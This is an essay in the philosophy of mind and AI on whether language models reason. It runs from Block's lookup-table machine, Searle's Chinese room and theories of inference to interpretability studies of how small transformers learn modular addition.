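*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by Ned Block, argues against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. By "intelligence" Block meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He attacked a strong version of the idea, which does not rely on human judges because they are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a simple program of the 1960s, picked out words such as "father" and replied with stock questions, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. This version also covers an intelligent person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid, since that person still has the capacity to reply sensibly.

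Block then described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence. A typist can produce only a limited number of sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is also finite. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and continues this way until the hour is up.

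The machine always replies sensibly, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view Block called psychologism.

To the objection that every computer owes its cleverness to its programmers, Block replied that a machine's intelligence would be its own if engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, just as people's intelligence is their own however much they owe to their parents. His argument against the machine that searches recordings would hold even if no one had programmed it. If the same recordings had come into existence by a cosmic accident, that machine would still only be searching a list.

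*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. The machine's most obvious weakness is talking about the present, since nobody could have recorded a comment on this morning's news in advance. Block replied that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. He also thought recordings could in principle cover sights and sounds. A Martian whose eyes registered only a grid of black and white dots could receive only finitely many pictures in a given time, and nobody would call it unintelligent for that reason. If he is right, the machine's behaviour need never reveal that it lacks intelligence.

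### How big the table would be

We can use language models to estimate the size of such a table. Suppose there are 50,000 possible tokens and a conversation lasts for 1,000 of them, which is a few minutes of talk. There are then 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Most of those strings are gibberish, which Block's machine would not need to store. But even if only two tokens on average made sense at each point, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations, or about 10³⁰¹. Block also described a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator supplies half the tokens, that leaves 2⁵⁰⁰ conversations, or about 10¹⁵⁰, still far too many to store.

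Block himself estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, but he did not think the number mattered. He was arguing against a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. Similarly, we can refute a definition of life that counts paper clips as living without having a better definition.

The argument proves much less about machines that someone could build. A machine that holds long, sensible conversations on any subject people raise cannot be working purely from a table of stored conversations, because the table would not fit in the universe. Its success is good evidence that it does more than look up whole conversations, though what it does may not be reasoning. Block imagined a hybrid that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It might do as well in a long test as most people, who would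 get bored and lose track of the conversation.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a 2026 post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He argues that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how large that system would have to be is an open question. He adds that language models prove it can be smaller than the visible universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

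The size of the table also depends on the test. A published exam with 1,000 fixed questions needs a table with only 1,000 entries, so a perfect score could come from memory alone. The same score is much better evidence of a method if the questions are new and the examiner chose them from an enormous range.

### A general method, human or not

Block argued that the method can matter without having to be the one humans use. He imagined that people had traded with Martians for years, enjoyed their films and written for their journals, and only then discovered that Martian minds work very differently from ours. For example, one mind might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another might first translate them into an artificial language that makes their logical form plain. The second can use simpler rules of inference but has to translate first. Block thought it would be "crude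 human chauvinism" to decide on such grounds that the Martians were not intelligent after all. His argument excludes at least one kind of process but allows many others. He thought an intelligent process must have a certain "richness", but admitted he could not say much about what that was.

Millière and Rathkopf hold that competence depends on how general and flexible a system's computations are, and in particular on whether it can apply them to new cases, so they deny that a memorised table of sums amounts to competence at addition. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that any substantial difference between a model's method and ours shows that the model's method lacks generality. A critic can point to good evidence that a model relies on a narrow trick without being chauvinistic, but the difference alone is not such evidence.

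Two of Block's other examples are problems for this criterion. In one, a man plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. (The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that this really happened.) The trick works in any position, including new ones, and requires no skill at chess. So a method's generality is not enough if somebody else is doing the thinking.

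The other example is a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. Block thought that such a machine could imitate someone doing philosophy without doing any philosophy. Millière and Rathkopf's criterion seems to favour the machine, since the machine could deal with any question the person could. Block admitted that his argument was incomplete. He took a similar view of a robot whose controller looks up a person's psychology in a manual. His reason, given in a footnote, was that the causal relations among the robot's states do not mirror those among our mental states. That reason might also count against his Martians, unless the mirroring can be very loose.

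### Calculators, chess engines and pupils

A general method can include memorised answers. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries and does not cover 1,000 + 1. A table for numbers of up to ten digits would need 10²⁰ entries. A schoolchild can do all these sums using the hundred memorised sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. The child's method is general because the rule combines the memorised sums.

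A pocket calculator has a rule of this kind built into its circuits, so it is competent at addition. The size of its display limits it much as running out of paper limits a pupil. Its competence at addition does not show that it reasons, because competence is specific to a kind of task, and a calculator cannot even work out from a story about apples whether to add or subtract. It also does not meet the definition proposed by Nwadike and colleagues, which says that a reasoner chooses its next operation based on its results so far.

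A chess engine searches through possible moves and replies and scores the positions they lead to, so it can find a good move in a position that nobody has reached before. Examining far more positions than any human player does not make it less competent at chess. Many engines also consult tables that give the outcome of practically every position with seven or fewer pieces. Programmers compiled these tables in advance by working backwards from the ends of games. With them, an engine can play an ending perfectly by looking up its moves, much as Block's machine looks up its replies. The same program can work out its moves in the middle of a game and look them up at the end, and an opponent who sees only the moves may not notice the change.

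A theorem prover has a better claim to reason. It takes premises on any subject, written in logical notation, and searches for a proof, with each step depending on what it has found so far. A person has to translate the problem into the notation first, and the prover would search forever on some invalid arguments. It also cannot make everyday inferences in which the premises make a conclusion likely without proving it. But it is competent at deduction, and anyone who thinks of reasoning as a process has little ground for denying that it reasons within that narrow field.

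Whether a pupil who follows a recipe is reasoning depends on the recipe. Some pupils learn to add whenever a problem contains the word "altogether". If Ann and Tom have 12 apples altogether and Tom has 5, such a pupil answers that Ann has 17. The pupil has a human brain, but the recipe is much less general than a calculator's method.

A pupil who has learned long division by rote can divide any whole number by any other except zero, without knowing why the steps work. Millière and Rathkopf's criterion for competence is how far a procedure will work, whether or not anyone understands it, so by that criterion this pupil is competent at division. The pupil may still be unable to explain the steps, notice an absurd answer or adapt the method to a new problem, but these are further competences that we can test separately. By contrast, Boghossian's taking condition requires the pupil to see how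 the steps support the answer. Searle's Chinese Room raises a similar worry about following rules without understanding.

### Human thought as the yardstick

One objection is that human thought is the only proper yardstick because it is the only sure case of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought only as a starting point. They borrow the term "investigative kinds" from the philosopher Ali Boyle for categories that researchers use to decide what to look for first, but that do not set necessary conditions. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a model adds might start by looking for something like carrying. If there is nothing like it, the researcher should then ask whether the model has some other general method. Millière and Rathkopf expect such work to lead eventually to new categories that suit machines better than people.

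Maudlin's version of the objection is harder to answer because it is about evidence, not the definition of competence. He says we attribute intelligence to other people when we have good reason to think they are doing something "appropriately similar" to what we do. He gives the example of recognising fruit in a grocery shop, where a quick look is enough unless we know that many people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, good answers from an unaided human are better evidence of intelligence than the same answers from a computer built by a large team of engineers. Maudlin does not insist on a human brain or even a biological one. He would find the inference much more plausible for a silicon-based alien that had evolved than for such a computer.

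He is right that a system's origins should affect what we conclude from its answers, but this is a reason to investigate further, not to reject every machine. Someone who suspects that an apple is fake can cut it open. Researchers can likewise examine a model's mechanisms and combine what they find with carefully designed tests, as Millière and Rathkopf recommend. It is still unclear how much similarity is "appropriate". Maudlin need not disagree with them if a similarly general method is enough, but if the steps must be similar too, he would have to deny that Block's Martians reason.

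### How general is general enough?

People's methods have limits too. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, and people judge an argument's logic less well when its subject misleads them. Competence can't require success in every case, because nobody would meet that standard.

Block faced a form of this problem in the objection that a proper test of conversation should have no fixed length, since any table must eventually run out. He replied that people run out too, since few could keep up a test for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred. A critic could answer that a person with unlimited memory and time could go on indefinitely, while the table still could not. Block agreed that this was probably true, but a critic who says so is relying on the mechanisms inside people and what they would do under better conditions, and has therefore given up defining intelligence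 by behaviour.

Daniel Dennett suggested a different repair to the definition: requiring a system to reply sensibly without an explosive growth in the amount of searching it has to do. Block pointed out that this is also a condition on what happens inside the system. He added that human thought may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful, in which case a strict version of the requirement would exclude humans.

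The exchange about unlimited memory suggests a more workable standard. A method is general enough for a kind of task if it fails only for lack of memory, time or attention. With more paper, a pupil can add longer numbers by the same rule, but a table of sums can't be extended unless someone else works out the new entries. Millière and Rathkopf make a similar allowance when they set aside auxiliary factors. By this standard, most adults are competent at addition and simple deduction, but not at every kind of reasoning, because people often rely on shortcuts that work only in familiar cases. It would be unfair to say that people who use such shortcuts reason but that a machine with equally limited ones does not.

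### The *Nature* comment and its critics

Chen and colleagues make the same demand for fairness in a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. They ask for breadth, meaning abilities in several fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. According to Johnson, they do not ask for perfection, because no individual is perfect, or for mastery of every task. Nobody thinks people are less intelligent because they cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they are sure that people are above it and a pocket calculator below. Chen concludes that current language models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do.

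They argue that we should judge machines by their behaviour, since we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. The comparison is fair about mistakes, which people also make, but it is less convincing about evidence, because we already know that other people have the same kind of brain as we do.

Conversation is particularly weak evidence. Johnson mentions a March 2025 finding by another group at the same university. Judges in a Turing test took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Since the model can't have been more human than the humans, the judges must have been responding to their own idea of how people talk.

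Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, found a tension in the definition. The piece under discussion starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but then treats the demand for bodily skills as a bias towards humans. Story thought a definition based on human abilities could hardly avoid such a bias.

In a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them could do the same with photographs they had never seen. The pigeons had learned more than a list of pictures, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

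The three critics also cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same ratings by different criteria, which does not show that they reasoned badly. More seriously, the models tended to be confident even when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while people became more cautious. Ignoring the strength of the evidence is a fault in any reasoner, human or not, so this criticism is not chauvinistic. The critics' wider claims about what models cannot do describe the systems of early 2026 and will probably become outdated sooner than the argument about processes.

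Other critics object to any comparison with people. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the comment's claim to functionalism. But Putnam's functionalism defines a mental state partly by its relations to other internal states, so a functionalist can reject Block's machine, which has hardly any internal states. The comment relies on behaviour, so it is more vulnerable to Block's argument than functionalism is.

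In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce intelligent behaviour, and the concept of intelligence comes from human minds in the first place. Engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens, which he considers a sufficient explanation of what they do. He allows that artificial general intelligence is possible, but says that establishing its existence would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

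This standard is too strict. A calculator's circuits fully explain its answers, but it still adds. If neuroscientists explained human behaviour just as fully, that would not show that people never reasoned. Vannacci also claims more knowledge of the mechanism than anyone has. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the comment, says that researchers do not understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems. Engineers know how they trained a network to predict the next token, but that training could produce a table of sums, a rule for carrying digits, or a method no person has used.

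## Does reasoning need understanding or consciousness?

A pupil who divides by rote gets the right answers without understanding why the steps work. John Searle thought that a computer understands even less than this pupil, because it can follow its program perfectly without understanding anything. If he was right and reasoning requires understanding, then running a program, however good, is not enough to make a machine reason.

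### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers infer that he did not eat it, although this is never stated, and Schank's program could do the same using stored information about restaurants. Searle objected to what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it. He had no objection to using such programs as tools for studying the mind.

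John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands out answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he knows what those stories are about.

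The argument goes like this:

1. A computer program is a set of rules for handling symbols according to their shapes.
2. Someone could follow any such rules, and give a Chinese speaker's answers, without understanding any Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing that would supply the understanding this person lacks.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding, whatever the program is.

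In Searle's terms, the program has syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (meanings for the symbols).

Searle's argument is about understanding. He stipulates that the man's answers are as good as anyone's, so the argument gives no reason to expect a computer to fail at any task. It is also broader than Block's argument, which is about a machine that only looks up its replies. Block allowed that a machine with a different program might be intelligent. Suppose the rules in the room are those of a theorem prover. The man reasons by following them if reasoning is a process, but not if reasoning requires someone to grasp the premises, because he cannot tell what the proof is about.

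When Searle presented his Chinese room argument to researchers, he heard the systems reply at Berkeley. It holds that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese. Searle added that his opponents credited the system with understanding only because it gave good answers, and whether good answers are enough was the point in dispute.

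Searle's answer about memorising is weaker than it looks, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. The man might contain a second thinker whose thoughts he cannot reach. Searle found this absurd but did not show it was impossible. Our sense of what the man would understand is also a poor guide at this scale. A language model that uses 100 billion adjustable connections for each token performs roughly 100 billion multiplications to produce it. Doing one a second without sleep, the man would need more than 3,000 years per token. None of this shows that the system understands. Searle's complaint about evidence stands until someone can say what about the system, besides its answers, would amount to understanding.

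The robot reply, from Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that the symbols have some connection with things in the world. Searle noted that this concedes that handling symbols is not enough. He then put the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from the camera and others move the arms, but the man doesn't know this, and they mean as little to him as before. Searle again assumes that if the man does not understand, nothing does. Anyone who thinks that meaning consists in the right connections with the world will ask whether the robot has those connections, and will consider the man's ignorance of them irrelevant.

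Some researchers proposed simulating every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that the man could run the same simulation with water pipes and valves. He thought a simulation would copy the pattern of activity but leave out the physical powers that produce understanding. He compared asking what else could have those powers to asking whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, which only experiment can settle. Searle regarded people as machines, so he accepted that machines can understand. His argument even allows that a computer could understand because of its physical make-up, but not because of its program alone. However, he did not identify the physical powers that matter, so it is hard to check whether a silicon chip has them.

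### Drawing a conclusion or just having another thought

Philosophers of inference ask what distinguishes drawing a conclusion from having one thought after another. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes waking up and remembering that it rained in the night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. This thinking is quick and nearly effortless, but he still counts it as something he does.

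Boghossian contrasts reasoning with the case of a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought reliably causes the second, but the man doesn't infer the second from the first. Boghossian thinks this is because the man doesn't take the first thought to support the second. He therefore proposes a "taking condition", under which a thinker must draw the conclusion because they take the premises to support it.

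Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, adds an argument from responsibility. We criticise people for reasoning badly but not for digesting badly, because they control their reasoning. He also thinks the condition explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem from the basic axioms of arithmetic in a single step. Although the theorem follows from the axioms, nobody can see in one step that it does. He says the taking is tacit when people reason quickly, as with someone who has learned to unlock a phone and no longer thinks about the procedure.

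By this standard, computers, including language models, do not infer, because we hold their designers or users responsible instead. Animals don't infer either, including the crows that avoided the trap. But Boghossian says he is choosing the notion of inference that matters for judging whether people's beliefs are rational. He allows that a looser notion, in which one state leads to another because of what the states represent, may well fit animals and machines. He therefore excludes machines more because of the notion he chose than because of any discovery about what they can do.

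### The tortoise's objection

The best-known difficulty for the taking condition comes from Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles wants the tortoise to infer from two premises, (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, that (Z) the two sides are equal to each other. The tortoise accepts A and B but asks why it must accept Z. Achilles adds (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but asks why it must accept Z given A, B and C, so Achilles has to add D. Months later he is still writing, and the tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far, with several million to come.

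Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion is one more belief from which the thinker has to infer the conclusion. For that inference, the thinker must again take the premises to support the conclusion, which adds another belief and requires another inference, and so on. A similar regress arises over how the thinker first came to believe that the premises support the conclusion. If the thinker inferred it, that earlier inference also required taking its premises to support its conclusion.

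Boghossian used to think these problems had no solution, but in 2018 he proposed one for each. First, a thinker reaches the most basic takings by intuition, through a vivid impression that whenever premises of a given form are true, the conclusion must be true, so no earlier inference is necessary. Second, a general state of mind can guide someone without further inference. A tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left, and a forehand otherwise, need not deduce each stroke. The tennis example answers the tortoise well, but it creates a new problem for Boghossian. If a general rule can guide a player directly, it could guide a reasoner the same way, and it is then unclear why the reasoner also needs a view about what supports what.

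### Inferring without taking

In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) discuss almost the same case as the one about the keys, in which someone rules out the jacket and concludes that the keys are in the bag. They agree that this involves more than two beliefs causing a third. But they object that young children seem to reason before they have any concept of a reason, or of one thing supporting another.

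McHugh and Way also argue that taking does not serve the purpose Boghossian gave it. Suppose the depressive did believe that his own enjoyment was evidence of suffering. That belief might still trigger the gloomy thought by mere habit, so we would have to specify the right kind of causal connection. Once we can do that, we can define inference by that connection and leave taking out. McHugh and Way keep only a weaker requirement, that reasoners *treat* their premises as supporting the conclusion. Someone who walks across a frozen pond treats the ice as safe, even if they never think about its safety. McHugh and Way's *What is Reasoning?* (2016) proposes that reasoning has a built-in aim, getting attitudes that fit, and that this aim sets the standard for reasoning well.

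Boghossian was interested in reasoning where thinkers know, or could come to know, their reasons. Siegel argues in *Inference without Reckoning* that many inferences don't fit this description. In one of her examples, a person queuing at a post office concludes that the clerk is kind. The person is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, expression and way of handling packages, but could not say so or state a rule connecting such things with kindness. In another, someone stops liking pepperoni pizza partly because it reminds them of an enemy who loves pepperoni, but doesn't realise this. An enemy's tastes are a poor reason to dislike a pizza, and Siegel argues that we can criticise the dislike on those grounds because a conclusion is only as good as the information behind it. She regards this dependence as the mark of inference. Boghossian can reply that these people do take their information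 to support their conclusions, but only tacitly. If even careful reflection would not reveal this, though, the taking condition loses the link with self-awareness that helped to motivate it.

Wright (2012), in an early comment on Boghossian's paper, also recommended dropping the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it cannot account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. The condition fits a philosopher checking a proof very well, but as a requirement on all reasoning it excludes too much of the reasoning people do every day.

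John Broome, another early commentator, kept the condition but made it much easier to satisfy. As McHugh and Way report his view, people implicitly take their premises to support a conclusion if they are disposed to believe the conclusion when they believe the premises, and to have this seem right to them. McHugh and Way doubt that having this disposition amounts to taking the premises to support the conclusion, and they don't think reasoning requires people to do so.

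### One chain of thought, two verdicts

Suppose someone asks a language model whether Ann can collect a parcel today, and the model writes: "The depot is closed on Sundays. Today is Sunday. So Ann cannot collect the parcel today."

The strict reading of the taking condition requires the model to represent the first two sentences as supporting the third, and to write the third because of that. The word "so" is weak evidence of this, since it is common in the model's training text and a chain of thought may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Boghossian, who would also require a thinker we could hold responsible for the step, would conclude that the model has not inferred anything.

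On Broome's dispositional reading, whether the model made an inference depends on what it would do in other cases. Someone could change the day to Monday and see whether the model stops concluding that Ann must wait, ask about a library that closes on Wednesdays, or insert a faulty step and see whether the model rejects it while still endorsing the sound one. A model that does all this reliably has the right disposition, and the step "seems right" to it only in the sense that it endorses the step when asked to check. On this reading, such a model did infer that Ann cannot collect her parcel. Anyone who requires "seeming right" to be a conscious feeling will not grant this, but that disagreement is about consciousness rather than inference.

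### Do language models only associate?

Gottlieb and colleagues present the most detailed recent argument that language models do not infer. They reject an easier argument by Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, that models do not think because a thinking model would have to be rational and models are not. A mistaken inference is still an inference, which is why a mathematics teacher can mark a pupil's inference as wrong.

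Their own argument turns on what can change a step in someone's thinking. A person who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it from then on, even after learning that somebody had poisoned it. Reasons do not dislodge an association. Two other things can: meeting the smell many times without any bad result, which psychologists call extinction, and pairing it with something of the opposite value, which they call counterconditioning. Inferences, by contrast, respond to reasons. The argument can be put in three lines:

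1. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a mental step, and reasons cannot, the step is probably an association.
2. Only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a language model's steps.
3. Therefore, if language models think at all, they probably only associate.

To support the second premise, Gottlieb and colleagues go through the ways to change a model. Further training on text looks like extinction. A model that had read only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would stop following "sleep" with "furiously" after training on enough of Wikipedia. Training on people's ratings looks like counterconditioning, because low scores discourage an answer. Conversation looks like an exception, because telling a model that Baltimore is not in Texas can improve its answer. They reply that nobody acts for a reason without believing it, that a model's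 beliefs would have to be in its weights (the strengths of its connections), and that the weights do not change during a conversation.

That reply is doubtful. People with severe amnesia cannot form lasting memories of new facts, yet they can follow a short argument because they reason from what is in their minds at the time. Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgements as thoughts, so they need a reason to deny that a model could hold a premise in the temporary activity of its network. They also grant that a model can pick up a rule such as y = 2x + 1 from three examples in a prompt, and that this does not look much like association. How someone learned a step in reasoning is also a separate question from what kind of step it is. Children, for example, learn arithmetic partly through praise and correction, but they do more than associate numbers.

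*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) defends a position closer to Searle's. Someone who sees smoke infers a real fire because they know that fires cause smoke, while a model given the word "smoke" often produces the word "fire" because the two occur together in its training texts. The paper accepts that the results can match human reasoning, since people's reasoning leaves patterns in what they write. The example illustrates the gap between words and things, but it is less convincing about the reasoning steps, because co-occurrence alone would not explain how a model changes its answer about Ann when Sunday becomes Monday. The paper also mentions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacies, but those models are several generations old.

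Rothschild, by contrast, thinks it takes little argument to show that models infer, once we see that they are not just repeating their training texts. He adds that even a model that did copy out a passage would first have to work out which passage answers the question, which is itself a very hard inference problem. He is right about questions phrased in new words, but a machine like Block's can find its reply by exact matching, without inferring anything. Rothschild and Boghossian need not disagree here, because Rothschild uses "inference" for a process and Boghossian uses it for an act that someone is answerable for.

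A 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, warns that the philosophical tradition may make inference too intellectual. It still recommends the tradition to engineers who want systems that better judge how far to trust their own conclusions. A system that could tell when its evidence was too weak would be a better reasoner whether or not reasoning, by definition, requires taking one's premises to support one's conclusion.

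### Inference without awareness

Searle tied understanding closely to consciousness, but one may exist without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that someone who rejects this link can hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could be conscious without understanding any language.

People reach some conclusions without knowing how. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked volunteers to tie them together. His intended solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, he walked past and casually set a cord swinging. Many of them then solved the problem within a minute, but fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord when he asked how they had done it. One,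 a professor of psychology, described picturing monkeys swinging through trees. Like Siegel's customer at the post office, these people were aware of their conclusion but not of what had led them to it.

Carlo Reverberi and colleagues looked for something closer to formal logic in *Deduction without awareness* (2012). Volunteers read a statement such as "if there is a 3, then there is an 8", and then the screen showed "there is a 3" too briefly to notice. They then judged whether a new number was odd or even. They were faster when the number was the one the premises implied, here 8, even when they reported no awareness of the second premise. The researchers did not find the same effect for "or" arguments like the one about the keys, so unconscious deduction may not extend far beyond the simplest cases.

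All these people were awake, and Reverberi's volunteers had consciously read the first premise, so the experiments are evidence only that a conscious person can make an inference without being aware of making it. They did not test whether something with no experiences at all could make inferences.

### Consciousness, life and moral status

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that intelligence could exist without consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he ties intelligence to what a system can do and consciousness to whether it has experiences. He suspects that people expect the two to come together in machines mainly because they do in humans. Seth also doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. He argues that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, and that the most basic purpose of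 these predictions is to regulate the body and keep it alive. If experience depends on this, perhaps only living things can be conscious, and a silicon machine could reason superbly without feeling anything.

Seth offers the connection between consciousness and life as a plausible hypothesis. A functionalist can reply that consciousness depends on the way a living body regulates itself, and that a machine organised in the same way would be conscious too. No experiment has settled this. But even a functionalist can separate reasoning from consciousness, since a theorem prover is competent at deduction and hardly anyone believes it has experiences.

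Whether reasoning needs consciousness matters for moral status, which a being has if we owe it something for its own sake. Many philosophers follow Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that the question about animals was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason. A newborn baby can be in pain even though it cannot follow a proof. If moral status depends on suffering, and a system can reason without having experiences, then evidence that a language model reasons is not by itself evidence that we can harm it.

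Followers of Immanuel Kant give reason a larger role, because they base moral status on rational agency. But by a rational agent they mean a being that can choose its own ends and answer for its choices, which is much closer to Boghossian's responsible thinker than to a system that reliably gets from premises to conclusions. So reasoning well would not be enough to establish a machine's moral status for them either. It could still be a reason to investigate, especially if Seth is wrong about the role of life and the organisation that makes some future machine a good reasoner also gives it experiences.

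## How do language models reach their answers, and how like ours are the steps?

Researchers know the most about the steps inside neural networks when the task is arithmetic. They have found memorised sums, ways of tracking a carried digit, and methods that children aren't taught at school.

A network's activity while it works on a problem is a long list of numbers. A researcher can train a separate program to read facts off that list, such as whether the answer is even. Millière and Buckner warn that success shows only that the information is there, not that the network uses it. If someone throws block letters into a pond, good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. So researchers also alter one part of the activity, often by copying in the activity from a different problem, and check whether the answer changes as their account of the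 mechanism predicts.

### Adding on a clock face

The best-understood case is a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Their clock had 113 hours, which makes 12,769 possible sums, and they trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it got nearly all the others right too.

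Nobody had given the network a method. Nanda and colleagues worked out that it places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. For a number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how far round the circle each step of one goes. It then combines the points for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

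cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the point for a + b. The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. On the circle with k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

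The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better than it had with nothing removed.

They also found that the network had been building this method well before its results on new sums improved. For a while it had a general method but still failed on new sums because memorised answers got in the way. Its results improved suddenly when training cleared those answers away. Millière and Rathkopf treat this interference as an auxiliary factor.

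### One task, several procedures

Similar networks don't always learn the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers to do arithmetic on a 59-hour clock. The only important difference between them was in attention, the mechanism that controls how much one part of the input influences another. One network's attention varied with the input, as it normally does, and that network learned Nanda's method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other network had constant attention and learned a different method, which they call the Pizza.

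The Pizza method also places both numbers on a circle, but then finds the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both make 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8 o'clock. Both are on the straight line from 2 to 8, as is the midpoint of every other pair that makes 4. The network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, which amounts to finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices.

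The method fails when the numbers are directly opposite each other. On the same clock, 1 + 7 makes 8 and 2 + 8 makes 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. With only one circle left, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

Only the Pizza network's confidence in the right answer depended on how far apart the two numbers were, which helped the researchers tell the two methods apart. This is the kind of evidence Pylyshyn recommended, and it shows that the two networks are at most weakly equivalent. Small changes in a network's size or in the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method side by side.

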